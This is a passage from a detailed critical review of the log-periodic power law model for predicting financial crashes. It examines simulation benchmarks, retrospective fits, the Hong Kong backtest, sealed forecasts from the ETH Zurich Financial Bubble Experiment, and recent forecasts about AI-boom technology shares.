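Here r_t is the day's return, μ is the average return, and z_t is a random draw from a distribution that produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009), in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, estimated a at 0.07 and b at 0.926 for the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008. With these values, a 5% fall when the typical daily move is 1% raises the next day's typical move to about 1.6%. The direction of the move is still unpredictable, so any log-periodic pattern in a GARCH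 series arises by chance.

Johansen and colleagues generated 1,000 GARCH series of 400 weeks each and fitted them with an extended LPPL curve, which has two extra parameters for fitting long histories. In 66 of the series, the exponent, the frequency and one of the extra parameters fell within the ranges that the researchers had set around the values for the 1929 and 1987 crashes. The researchers set aside 64 of these series because they did not look much like the market before those crashes. Most of the mismatch was that they had only one or two oscillations. One of the remaining two had parameter values on the edge of the permitted ranges.

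Johansen and colleagues described the result as roughly 95% confidence for a single event, which is about what 66 in 1,000 implies. Other papers from the group made stronger claims. Sornette and Johansen reported that only two of the 1,000 series had qualified, gave the confidence level as 99.8%, and did not mention the other 64. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit, in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999), wrote that such patterns "essentially never occurred" in about 100,000 years of synthetic trading. The 1,000 series total only about 7,700 years, though the paper also cites earlier work by Johansen, which may account for the rest.

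The choice between 66 and two greatly changes the risk of a false alarm. If 6.6% of patternless series qualify, an analyst who examines ten unrelated markets has about an even chance of finding at least one false pattern. If 0.2% qualify, the chance is about 2%. The lower figure depends on a visual comparison for which the researchers gave no numerical rule. Requiring more than two oscillations is reasonable, but an analyst should fix that rule before seeing the fits and apply it equally to real crashes.

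Lin and colleagues replaced the visual comparison with numerical limits. A fit qualified if m was between 0.1 and 0.9, ω was between 6 and 13, the hazard stayed positive, and t_c fell within a year of the last price. Only three of 2,000 GARCH series (0.15%) qualified. They then moved a window of 750 trading days along the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008, in steps of 25 days, and 14 of the 563 windows (2.5%) qualified. This is much better evidence than the earlier test, because windows of real prices met the same explicit limits more than ten times as often as the artificial series did.

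The 14 windows represent about five episodes rather than 14 separate successes, because neighbouring windows share 725 of their 750 days and all 14 end in 1987, 1994, 1997, 1998 or 1999. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, refitting 100 markets every week would mean 5,200 fits a year, about 10 of which would qualify by chance, probably in clusters.

### What a rejected benchmark leaves open

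Feigenbaum objected that each of these experiments rules out only one random process, and that the researchers had picked the processes for their simplicity. Economists no longer believe that share prices follow a random walk. GARCH describes ordinary periods well, but the simulated GARCH markets crashed much less often than real ones, so they were a poor guide to how prices behave before a crash.

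Sornette and Johansen called the first point a truism, because scientists never prove a theory and can only reject its rivals one at a time. On the second, they argued that if the standard benchmark cannot produce enough crashes, real markets contain something that needs a new explanation. They conceded that rejecting one model after another will never prove that log-periodicity exists.

GARCH does leave something out, but the missing feature need not be log-periodic. Suppose investors chase recent gains, so that prices sometimes accelerate smoothly before they fall. Price histories from such a market could meet the LPPL conditions more often than GARCH series do, despite containing no true oscillations. A comparison with GARCH would then count as evidence for the LPPL, even though a simpler curve was the right model.

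Simulation can show that a particular random process is unlikely to have produced the data. It can also show that a method performs poorly even on data that suit it, as Brée and colleagues' experiment did for t_c. But a low false-alarm rate applies only to the kinds of data the researchers simulated. The same limit applies to Epoch AI's simulated test of its method for detecting breaks in AI progress.

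### Smooth curves and collapsing networks

Jeevanige and colleagues included smooth curves among their controls. They first measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a fit accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. LPPL fits scored 0.999 on data that contained an LPPL curve, 1.000 on a plain power law and 0.996 on an S-shaped logistic curve. The perfect score on the power law was inevitable, because a power law is an LPPL curve with oscillations of size zero. The logistic result is more revealing, because the LPPL formula is built around a singularity and a logistic curve never approaches one.

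The researchers then counted the oscillations in each fit. If T₁ is the time left until t_c at the start of the data and T₂ is the time left at the end, the number of full cycles is

N = ω × ln(T₁/T₂) / 2π

Data with a genuine pattern gave about four cycles. The researchers set a minimum of three, following guidance in earlier literature. They then tried this rule on five kinds of data without the pattern, 40 series of each, and compared it with a stricter four-part test.

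| Data without the pattern | False positives, counting cycles only | False positives, four-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 85% | 0% |
| Pure noise | 60% | 0% |
| Straight line | 3% | 0% |
| Logistic curve | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential growth | 0% | 0% |

The power law fails so badly because the frequency has no effect on the fit when the oscillations are almost zero. The program can then return almost any ω, including one that implies many cycles. Elsewhere the researchers report only about 0.4 cycles for a power law, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% unless the 0.4 comes from a single example.

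To pass the four-part test, a fit must meet all of these conditions:

- It has at least three cycles.
- After the analyst subtracts a plain power law, what is left contains a regular cycle in ln(t_c − t), so strong that noise would produce it at most once in 1,000 tries.
- The oscillations account for at least 10% of the variation that the power law leaves unexplained.
- The F-statistic, which weighs the improvement in fit against the number of extra parameters, is at least 10.

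Every series with a genuine pattern passed, and none of the 200 others did. With 40 series of each kind, the false-positive rate for any one kind could still be as high as 7%. The last three conditions were added because counting cycles failed on power laws and noise, so success on those kinds of data was expected.

None of the five kinds was a random walk or a GARCH process, which is a serious gap for anyone applying the test to share prices. In their standard forms, the second and fourth conditions assume that errors are independent from one observation to the next. Errors persist in a random walk, so both conditions can indicate a strong cycle where there is none. Feigenbaum's significance test had a similar weakness.

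The test could also miss real patterns in market data. In the network data, it detected 85% of patterns whose oscillations were 2% as large as the power-law term, and all at 5% or more. For typical crash fits, the rule against a negative hazard limits the oscillations to about 5%, so many permissible patterns would be near the limit of what the test can detect, even without market noise. Cycles also take time to accumulate. With 750 trading days of prices and the average ω of 6.36, a fit cannot contain three cycles until about 41 days before t_c.

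Finally, Jeevanige and colleagues tested the LPPL on collapses that they had not designed to be log-periodic. They simulated a network of six nodes with limited capacity and slowly increased the traffic. Overloaded nodes failed and passed their load to their neighbours, which could then fail too. Under rules that required three positive results in a row, the LPPL gave no warning before any of the 12 collapses. Fits to these data had a median of only 0.63 cycles, so the absence of a log-periodic pattern was a correct finding.

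A method that looks for slower recovery from small disturbances warned of three of the 12 collapses, on average 41 steps ahead. A machine-learning classifier warned of all 12, on average 334 steps ahead, with no false alarms in the calm period before traffic began to rise. The classifier was trained on other collapses in the same simulator, an advantage that stock-market forecasters lack because they have so few crashes to learn from.

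The researchers acknowledge that the simulated network represents only one way for a system to fail. But its failures spread from neighbour to neighbour, much as selling spreads among the traders in Johansen and colleagues' model, and no log-periodic oscillations appeared. Contagion alone is therefore not enough to produce them. In the crash model, the oscillations come from the special structure of the diamond network, and a market without such a structure could crash with no log-periodic warning.

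## Fits to past market crashes

Most of the published evidence for the LPPL comes from curves fitted to bubbles after they had burst. In *Log-periodic power law bubbles in Latin-American and Asian markets*, Johansen and Sornette analysed 22 bubbles and found that the curve described them adequately with very few exceptions. Johansen and colleagues wrote in 1999 that they knew of no major crash after an extended bubble in the previous two decades without a log-periodic pattern. The fitted values also tend to agree, with ω at about 6.9 ± 1.3 in 17 of the 20 crashes that Sornette and Johansen compiled.

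These studies start from a known crash and work backwards. In *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, Sornette and Zhou acknowledge that the earlier work used the date of each crash to identify the bubble before it. They regard this as a normal first stage of research, in which scientists collect cases and look for regularities before they test predictions on new data. But a researcher who knows the date also makes several other choices with that knowledge, and each can make the pattern look more reliable than it would be for a forecaster.

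### Which falls count as crashes

Sornette and colleagues say that the LPPL applies to endogenous crashes, which grow out of a bubble, but not to exogenous ones, which are caused by outside news. They cite a survey of 49 exceptionally large falls in various markets, in which Johansen and Sornette classed 25 as endogenous, 22 as exogenous and two as part of Japan's long decline after 1990.

According to Sornette and Zhou, the survey classed a fall as endogenous if an LPPL curve fitted the prices before it. If no curve fitted, the researchers looked for news that could explain the fall, and found it. This rule makes every endogenous crash a success for the LPPL by definition. Later researchers have not kept endogenous crashes separate from those caused by news. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* lists the "COVID-induced" crash of 2020 among the model's successes,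 although a pandemic is clearly outside news.

How far the market must fall for a warning to count as correct is also a matter of judgement. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* (2000) counts a warning for October 1997 as a false alarm because the market dropped only 7% and soon recovered, whereas Sornette and Johansen cite the same warning as a success that earned a 400% profit.

In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph set an explicit rule for identifying crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. A peak starts a crash if the index has not been higher in the previous 262 weekdays, about a year, and then falls by at least 25% within 60 weekdays. Between 1970 and 2008, 11 crashes meet this rule. Eight of them appear in two studies that Johansen and Sornette published in 2001, and two, in 2000 and 2007, came later.

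The remaining crash, in 1981, fell within the period of the earlier studies, but they left it out. Brée and Joseph found that requiring a larger or faster fall to exclude it would also exclude the crashes of 1978, 1994 and 1997, which the studies had included. The rise before the 1981 crash lasted only seven months, but the studies had fitted a six-month rise before the 1971 crash.

### Where the bubble starts and which price to fit

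The earlier studies normally began each fit at the lowest point since the previous crash. For four of the eight Hong Kong crashes, they used a later start: by two months for 1971, 20 months for 1987, 26 months for 1994 and 37 months for 1978. Johansen told Brée and Joseph that in such cases the next bubble had not yet begun at the low point. Brée and Joseph could see why the start was moved for 1978, when prices had been flat for a long time, and for 1987, when two smaller rises and falls came first, but they found the other two changes harder to explain.

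Sornette and colleagues conceded that Brée and Joseph had chosen starting dates more consistently. Their own remedy was to fit the model from many starting dates. This prevents a researcher from picking one convenient date, but in a retrospective study the data used in each fit can still end just before a known crash.

The researcher must also choose between fitting the price and fitting its logarithm. The crash model's formula is for the log price because the model assumes that a crash cuts the whole price by a fixed fraction. Johansen and Sornette used the raw price for seven of the eight Hong Kong bubbles. They justified this by assuming that a crash wipes out only a fraction of the amount by which the price exceeds the asset's fundamental value.

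That argument also requires the price rise during the bubble to be much smaller than the gap between the starting price and the fundamental value. The fundamental value cannot be negative, so this condition fails if the price doubles. Brée and Joseph found that the price more than doubled in six of the eight bubbles, including a fivefold rise before the 1987 crash. The studies had used the raw price for five of those six.

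Sornette and colleagues agree that the log price follows from the model, but suggest fitting both the log price and the raw price and comparing the results. For the 1973 crash, Brée and Joseph's best fit had an ω of 11.1 with the log price but 1.45 with the raw price. Someone who tries both and reports the better one has two chances to find an acceptable fit.

### Seven of eleven Hang Seng crashes

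A fit must also have parameters in the accepted ranges. Brée and Joseph took their ranges, 0.15 to 0.51 for m and 4.8 to 7.92 for ω, from a survey of past crashes. They counted their best fits as in range for seven of the 11 crashes, all but those of 1973, 1980, 1981 and 2000. One of the seven, the fit for 1971, had an ω of about 4.3, which is a little too low.

Seven out of 11 is a better result for the model than it may seem, because the ranges are narrow. The range for ω extends one standard deviation either side of the average, and the range for m appears to do the same. If both parameters vary independently and follow normal distributions, only about 47% of genuine LPPL bubbles would fall inside both ranges. To interpret the result, a forecaster would also need to know how often price rises that did not end in a crash qualify, which Brée and Joseph did not test.

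The three crashes that the earlier studies had not fitted are more informative, because they played no part in setting the ranges. The best fits for 1981 (m = 2.41, ω = 3.02) and 2000 (m = 1.00, ω = 18.35) were far outside the ranges. Only the fit for 2007 (m = 0.20, ω = 5.41) fell within them.

In two cases, choosing a fit with parameters in the acceptable ranges did give a better date than choosing the closest fit. For 2000, the best fit put the critical time 290 days after the peak, while a fit with acceptable parameters put it nine days after, with a typical error only 5% larger. For 1980, the best fit put it 52 days after the peak, while an acceptable fit put it three days after, with an error 6% larger.

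But all these price series ended on the day of the peak, which no forecaster could have identified at the time. A fitted t_c has to come after the last price, so a fit that places it as early as possible will look like a perfect forecast. The 2007 fit placed t_c one day after the last price, and so did the rejected fit for 1981.

The success in 2007 also depends on the range chosen for ω. In their own test on Hong Kong prices, Sornette and Johansen required ω to be between 6 and 9, which would exclude 2007 and at least four of the other six qualifying crashes. *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010) fitted the same Hong Kong bubble with ω restricted to between 7 and 11. It obtained an ω of 8.9 and a critical time in February 2008, more than three months after the peak, and called the fit satisfactory.

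Sornette and Johansen describe a retrospective test on 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1910 and 1996. Six had both a close fit and acceptable parameters, and all six came before the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. This is better evidence than a collection of fits to crashes, because most of the 50 stretches could have produced a false alarm and didn't. But the six stretches cover only three episodes, and the researchers learned of the slow fall in 1962 after the fit had indicated it.

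### The last year before October 1987

Feigenbaum tested how much the most famous example, the October 1987 crash, depends on the last stretch of data. A fit to daily changes in the log of the S&P 500 up to the end of September 1987 gave a critical time of 7 October, 12 days before the crash. When Feigenbaum ended the data on 5 June 1986 instead, the log-periodic term lost its borderline significance and the critical time moved to 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data ended and 16 months before the crash.

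Feigenbaum also tested whether the pattern appears only before crashes by picking a fall of about 1% at random, a 0.84% drop in December 1985. The curve accounted for 94% of the variation in log prices over the preceding year and a half, compared with 93% to 98% before the four largest falls between 1962 and 1998. Jeevanige and colleagues consider false confidence from such high scores the method's main practical risk.

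Sornette and Johansen replied that they would never have accepted the 1985 fit because its m was 3.53, which is fair, since their theory requires m to be below 1. But the same rule excludes the closer of Feigenbaum's two fits to log prices before the 1987 crash, which had an m of 1.06. The other fit had an acceptable m of 0.74, but its squared error was 20% larger. Accepting the less close fit for 1987 is reasonable only if less close fits are also considered for 1985, and neither side reported whether any of those is acceptable.

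On the missing year, they compared Feigenbaum to a physicist who studies a critical point but discards the 15% of measurements closest to it, which are the most important. The formula partly supports this objection, because most of the pattern appears late in the bubble. With an ω of 6.36, an eight-year bubble completes about 1.8 cycles before its last 16 months, and another 3.2 from then until 20 days before t_c.

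The physicist, however, can find the critical point by repeating the experiment. A forecaster on 5 June 1986 had only the fit, which put t_c two weeks away. That estimate implied that nearly all the important data were already available, and the forecaster could not tell from it that the crash was still 16 months away. Advice to use data close to t_c is easy to follow after a crash, but following it beforehand requires knowing t_c, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate.

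Sornette and Johansen could have rejected the June 1986 forecast on grounds available at the time. Feigenbaum used their extended curve, which includes a time scale for the change between its early and late behaviour. The shortened fit gave a time scale of 1,285 years, while Sornette and Johansen's own tests had required 3 to 16 years. Applying that rule would have avoided a false alarm but would not have produced a warning for October 1987.

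Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, added that the shortened series was meant to test whether the pattern ran through most of the supposed bubble, not to estimate t_c. Researchers in the field also routinely drop the last days or even months before a crash from their own fits. If the data nearest to t_c matter most, that practice also needs justification.

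A forecaster who keeps refitting the curve can get frequent warnings. *On the nature of the stock market* reports that daily fits to the value of a portfolio produced 30 predicted crashes in 63 weekdays.

### Nine alarms in Hong Kong

Sornette and Johansen partly reproduced a forecaster's situation with a backtest, which applies a method to past data as if each date were the present. They moved a window of about 18 months through the Hang Seng index from 1980 to 1999, one trading week at a time. They counted a fit as an alarm if m was between 0.1 and 0.8, ω was between 6 and 9, B was negative, and neighbouring windows gave similar results.

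| Alarm | What followed | How the main calculation counts it |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 1981 | 30% decline | Correct |
| May 1984 | 30% decline | Correct |
| March–April 1985 | No crash | False |
| August–October 1987 | 50% decline | Correct |
| April–May 1989 | 35% decline | Correct |
| July–September 1991 | 7% fall in one day | False |
| May–July 1992 | 15% decline | False (marginal) |
| October–November 1993 | 20% decline | False (marginal) |
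| July–September 1997 | 35% decline | Correct |

The method also missed a 25% fall in July and August 1990. That makes six crashes, five of them predicted. To find how likely this was by luck, the researchers divided the 20 years into 120 two-month periods and imagined a forecaster who picks nine of them at random. The probability of hitting at least five of the six crash periods is

P = [C(6,5) × C(114,4) + C(6,6) × C(114,3)] / C(120,9)

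Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first term is the number of selections with five crash periods and four quiet ones, and the second is the number with all six crash periods and three quiet ones. They add up to about 40.3 million of the 10.5 trillion selections, or 3.85 in a million, which Sornette and Johansen give as 3.8. A random forecaster would hit 0.45 crashes on average.

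The arithmetic is correct, but the result needs several assumptions:

- The researchers fixed the rules for alarms and crashes without using the crashes in the test.
- The list of crashes is complete.
- A forecaster without skill is equally likely to choose any nine periods.
- Each alarm occupies a single two-month period, and a correct alarm falls in the same period as its crash.

The first assumption is partly false, because the researchers had already fitted the 1987 and 1997 crashes in earlier work. Without those two crashes and their alarms, the method predicted three of four crashes with seven alarms. The probability of doing at least that well by luck rises to about 5 in 10,000, which is still small. Any other adjustments they made are harder to judge, because they declined to disclose their full technique.

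The list of crashes is also uncertain, but the method's apparent skill does not depend on one particular list. The 1981 fall counts as a success here, although the same paper omits it from its catalogue of Hong Kong bubbles. A later list by Sornette and Zhou leaves out 1981, 1984 and 1990 but includes the crash of January 1994. Four of the nine alarms were correct by that list, and the method missed no crash after its first window ended in 1981. If each correct alarm shares a two-month period with its crash, the probability of getting this result by luck is about 15 in a million.

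Feigenbaum questioned the comparison with random choice because fits might qualify mostly in windows without a large fall. The alarms would then show only that the market had gone some time without one. In Hong Kong, falls of 10% or more came about every two and a half years, so another would usually follow before long. This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to raise an alarm after every long rise without a large fall and compare the results with those from the fits.

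The weight Feigenbaum's explanation deserves depends on how soon the crashes followed the alarms, which Sornette and Johansen did not report. They counted an alarm as correct even if its critical time was wrong. The 1981 alarm began in August, about three weeks after the peak that Brée and Joseph date to 17 July.

Sornette and Johansen say that their result is robust to large changes in the length of the periods, but the same formula gives very different answers for longer ones. The probability of five hits would be about 1 in 1,000 with 40 half-year periods and 3.8% with 20 calendar years. The nine alarms fell in nine different years and the six crashes in six, so the yearly calculation doesn't require more exact dates. Using whole years discards real information if every crash did follow within weeks, but the figure of 3.8 in a million depends on that precision for every correct alarm.

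Sornette and Zhou later built a more systematic alarm. They fitted the curve over nine window lengths and recorded five quantities from each fit, 45 in all. For the Dow Jones index, they kept 31 of these quantities and searched 37,882 combinations of yes-or-no conditions for ones that were common before crashes and rare at other times. They trained the system on hundreds of trading days around three crashes, but those days came from only three bubbles, which leaves a lot of room for overfitting.

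With the settings from the Dow, the system identified two of seven Hong Kong crashes. After the researchers retrained it on the Hong Kong crashes of 1987 and 1997, it produced 15 alarms. They classed six as successes (including the two from training), six as false and three as unclear. The improvement may reflect real differences between markets, as the researchers suggest, but it weakens the claim that the same pattern precedes crashes everywhere. They classed an alarm in September 1981 as false, although the earlier backtest had counted an alarm from August and September of that year as correct.

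### When crashes are rarer

Hong Kong is an unusually favourable place to test a crash alarm because it has so many crashes. Six in 120 periods give a base rate of 5%. The backtest caught five of the six, or 83%, and raised false alarms in four of the 114 periods without a crash, or 3.5%. For a base rate b, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.833b / [0.833b + 0.035(1 − b)]

The table applies this to a century, which has 600 two-month periods, and assumes that the method performs equally well everywhere.

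| Average time between crashes | Correct alarms per century | False alarms per century | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years (Hong Kong) | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| 10 years | 8.3 | 20.7 | 29% |
| 20 years | 4.2 | 20.9 | 17% |
| 50 years | 1.7 | 21.0 | 7% |

In a market with fewer crashes, a model raises about as many false alarms, because almost every period is quiet in any market, but its correct alarms fall in proportion to the number of crashes. An investor who learned from Hong Kong that an alarm is right more than half the time would therefore trust alarms far too much in a market that crashes once in 20 years.

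These figures are uncertain, because four false alarms in 114 periods are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. If the rate were 7% instead of 3.5%, only 9% of alarms would be correct in the market with a crash every 20 years.

In *Predicting critical crashes?* (2003), von Bothmer and Meister report success rates for crash predictions on the Dow Jones index. The usual parameter ranges gave 9%, their rule against a negative hazard gave 25%, and both together gave 54%. The combined figure suggests that a stricter filter can remove many false alarms, though they calculated it on past data. When scoring awkward cases, they treated the crashes of 1932 and 1933, which the method had not directly predicted, as part of the bubble that burst in 1929. They also suggested that two falls in 1997 and 1998, both just under their 15% threshold, might be one crash in two steps.

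## Forecasts published before the predicted date

A forecaster who names a date before it arrives cannot choose the crash, the starting point or the price series to suit the outcome. This removes most of the problems with fits to past crashes. But the forecaster can still publicise only the successes, or decide afterwards what counts as one.

### The bond bet of 1995 and the share bet of 1997

Aguilar's bet on Japanese government bonds, based on the false alarm of May 1995, became public three years later when Laloux and colleagues disclosed it. They attributed the forecast to a private communication from Sornette. Aguilar staked less than 1% of the money his company managed. No crash came, and he avoided a loss only by trading carefully. Laloux and colleagues described the bet because papers by Sornette and others had presented a winning bet on a fall in October 1997 as proof of the method,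 without mentioning the earlier one.

The 1997 bet paid five to one, which implies about a 20% chance of such a fall if the options were fairly priced. Someone with no skill who makes two bets at those odds has a 36% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

Several people predicted the October 1997 fall. Belgian physicists announced their prediction in a magazine on 18 September. Laloux and colleagues also calculated that a low was due around the end of October, but they thought the evidence was too weak to bet on.

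Their calculation used the dates of major lows in the S&P 500, without fitting a seven-parameter curve. The first four lows, between 1994 and August 1997, were 403, 182 and 97 trading days apart. The second gap was 0.45 times the first, and the third was 0.53 times the second. If the fourth gap were 0.49 times the third, the average of these ratios, it would last about 48 trading days, give or take four. The October low came 44 trading days after the August low.

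By the same arithmetic, another low was due about 20 trading days later, at the end of November, and perhaps a further low nine days after that. All the remaining gaps add up to roughly 37 trading days, which puts the critical time in mid-December. Neither low appeared, and the index reached a record high about a month after the October fall.

A defender could answer that the lows were chosen by eye and that the final ones might blur together over days or weeks. Laloux and colleagues accepted that the final lows might blur, but insisted that at least a sixth should have been visible. They also found two extra obvious lows between the first and second in Hong Kong's index, which break the regular sequence there. A different group, using a related method, had also predicted the October fall. It then predicted a 13% fall in the S&P 500 for March 1998, but the index rose by 5%.

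### Sealed forecasts from Zurich

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich later designed an experiment to rule out selective reporting. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not. They did not want to release the forecasts immediately, partly for fear of legal liability and of encouraging speculation.

One group wrote down each forecast, posted only its hash on a public server that recorded the date, and released the forecast about six months later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string. After the release, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the forecast had not been changed.

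Each week the group scanned thousands of price series and selected those with the strongest LPPL pattern. For each selected series, they used a bootstrap to generate 10 artificial price histories and refitted the curve to each. They published the ranges that held the middle 60% and the middle 90% of the resulting critical times. They interpreted these as 60% and 90% probabilities that the bubble would end inside the range.

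The first volume contained four forecasts, three from 2 November 2009 and one, for cotton, from 23 December.

| Asset | 60% range | What followed | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped; the largest fall was 11% | Success |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year; the largest fall was 0.7% | Bubble ended just before the forecast |
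| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | 13% fall over 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | 12% fall over 32 days, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

The group had not defined success in advance, and acknowledged that a precise definition would have been better, so the verdicts depend on different measures. Brazil's 11% fall came about two weeks after even the 90% range had ended. The group counted Brazil as a success because growth had dropped to almost zero around the predicted time. But it estimated growth by smoothing prices over 120 or 180 days centred on each date, which is too coarse to show whether a change fell within a 33-day range.

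Gold's fall began inside its 60% range, but that range covered 113 of the 177 days from the forecast to the last price the group examined. A fall beginning on a random day in that period would have had a 64% chance of being inside the range. The 90% range ran until September 2010 and covered the whole period, so it would have included any fall that began in that time.

Falls of this size are also common. If a price moves randomly by about 1% a day with no trend, its largest fall from a peak over six months will average about 12%. The typical fall is smaller if the price is trending upward and larger if it is more volatile. The group noted that cotton prices had fallen by similar amounts during the previous year.

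They also introduced a "bubble index" to check whether each asset had been in a bubble. The index measures how well the LPPL curve fits the price, so it is not independent evidence for assets the group had chosen because the curve fitted them. It did identify one mistake by indicating that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast.

The experiment tried to predict moderate corrections because the group considered major crashes, which come once or twice a decade at most, too rare to test within an academic career. Even a perfect record would therefore not have shown whether the method could predict a crash like the one in 1987.

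The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) listed seven bubbles as of 12 May 2010. They again included gold and cotton, this time priced in Swiss francs. The first volume had concluded that gold left its bubble during the winter. If both volumes were right, gold was in a bubble again within months.

The second volume gave dates for palladium, platinum, American property shares and the Nasdaq index. Its summary document lists no scores, and the group published its analysis separately. A score for the Nasdaq forecast would depend heavily on the scoring rule. The forecast's 60% range ran from 5 July to 12 August. The index had peaked in late April, before the forecast, and had fallen about 17% by 2 July, the last trading day before the range opened. It then rose, and a smaller fall began in August, inside the range. A scorer could count the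 forecast as a success because of the August fall, or as a failure because the main fall was already over.

### Twenty-seven bubbles and one bad week

The third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) was much larger, identifying 27 bubbles from prices up to 10 November 2010 and giving dates for 25 of them. When the researchers revealed the forecasts in May 2011, they scored each one −1, 0 or 1, and called the scores "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 of the 27 assets a 1 for the diagnosis of a bubble. On timing, excluding copper and sugar, 15 of the 23 forecasts scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1.

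This record is less impressive than it looks because most of the prices fell at about the same time. The researchers marked every asset that had a major correction within three days of 10 November. At least 21 of the 27 did, including at least 13 of the 15 with the top score for timing. Four of the dated assets avoided the correction: the Jakarta share index, F5 Networks, Starbucks and United Rentals. Of these, only F5 Networks had the top score.

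Most of the successes therefore reflect a single event. Shares and commodities fell together in many countries that week, when investors feared that China would raise interest rates. Stable markets might have fallen on the same news, although the LPPL's defenders could say that it only triggered falls in markets that were already unstable.

Several of the assets were also nearly the same investment. The list included three overlapping indices of American technology shares and two broad commodity indices. It also included copper, a large copper producer and the Australian dollar, whose value tends to follow commodity prices. The forecasts were as similar to one another as the outcomes were, with 21 of the 25 ranges opening between 3 and 20 November.

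A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence such a list contains. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent outcomes. With 25 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. The true correlation is unknown, but the shared fall suggests that it was high.

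The S&P 500 fell by 3.9% between 5 and 16 November and was back above its earlier peak by 8 December. Falls of that size are also common, since an index that moves randomly by 1% a day has about an even chance of a 4% fall at some point within a month. Many of the assets on the list were more volatile than that, so larger falls would have been just as common for them.

The cotton forecast got the top score. Its 60% range was only two days long, 12 and 13 November, and the price fell sharply from around $1.50 a pound. But by March 2011, two months before the researchers revealed their scores, the price had passed $2. An investor who sold because of the forecast and stayed out would have missed a gain of about a third.

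F5 Networks provides better evidence because its shares fell separately from the rest. Its predicted range ran from 27 December to 9 March, and the shares fell by about a fifth in one day in January, after the company's revenue forecast disappointed investors. But companies report results every quarter, so a ten-week range is likely to include a report, and reports often move share prices sharply.

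The group disclosed every alarm, as it had promised. To compare the alarms with chance, a reader would also need to know what happened to the thousands of series that the group scanned but did not select. If half of those also had a major correction that week, a rate of 21 in 27 would still be better than chance, but much less impressive. If 80% did, the selection added nothing. With the same data, a reader could also count the bubbles the method missed.

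Blok's dissertation, *On the nature of the stock market*, produced many crash forecasts from daily fits. In a small-scale test, Blok compared a hypothetical portfolio's returns on days with and without a forecast, and found weak evidence that the pattern precedes falls. The signal was probably "too indistinct" for reliable predictions.

### Later forecasts and AI shares

Outside the experiment, there is no fixed list of the group's attempted predictions. In *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009) count as successes their predictions of peaks in British house prices in 2004, American house prices in 2006, oil in 2008 and Chinese shares in 2007 and 2009.

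The 2009 forecast for Shanghai is one of the strongest in the literature. On 10 July, members of the group publicly gave a 60% range of 17 to 27 July for the index's peak. The index peaked on 4 August, eight days after the range ended, and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. A trader could still have used the warning. The British case is much weaker, because house prices slowed after mid-2004 and then kept rising until 2007.

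Jiang and colleagues admit that other predictions went worse. In 2002, Sornette and Zhou forecast that American shares would continue to follow a downward log-periodic path, but the market reached its low that October and rose strongly in 2003. Jiang and colleagues classify this forecast separately because it extrapolated a decline rather than predicting the end of a bubble. The distinction is reasonable, and the 2002 paper had presented its forecast as a test of a separate hypothesis. Calculating a success rate still requires the full list of forecasts in each class.

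Forecasters have since moved away from naming a single date. *Real-Time Prediction and Post-Mortem Analysis of the Shanghai 2015 Stock Market Bubble and Crash* (Sornette, Demos and colleagues, 2015) describes a "confidence" indicator, the share of time windows in which the fit passes the filter. The first sealed forecasts contained similar counts. The fit passed the filter in 69 of 212 windows for Brazil (33%) and in 11 of 619 for the euro bonds (2%), whose forecast did worst. The indicator is useful for comparing assets, but it is not the probability of a crash, because the windows overlap.

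Much current work is still retrospective. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* analyses the Tehran market's 2020 crash. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, combined the LPPL curve with measures of news coverage and trained a neural network to recognise bubbles. They report an average return of 34% a year on American shares in a backtest from 2018 to 2024. But they used the LPPL curve to help label bubbles in the training data, so the network partly learned to reproduce the curve's classifications, including any false alarms.

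Grobys (2025), in *Magnificent 7*, studied seven large American technology companies, several of them central to the AI boom. Using prices up to 17 January 2025, Grobys found strong evidence of bubbles in four of them and forecast regime changes between February and June.

Technology shares did fall steeply from February to early April, with the worst days following the announcement of new American tariffs, but they then recovered. According to *AI bubble*, an online encyclopedia article, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, became the first company to reach a market value of $4 trillion in July 2025. The forecast was therefore right only if "regime change" means a large temporary fall rather than the end of the rise. The same article says Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a single day in January, shortly before the forecast period began, after investors learned of a cheap and capable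 Chinese AI model.

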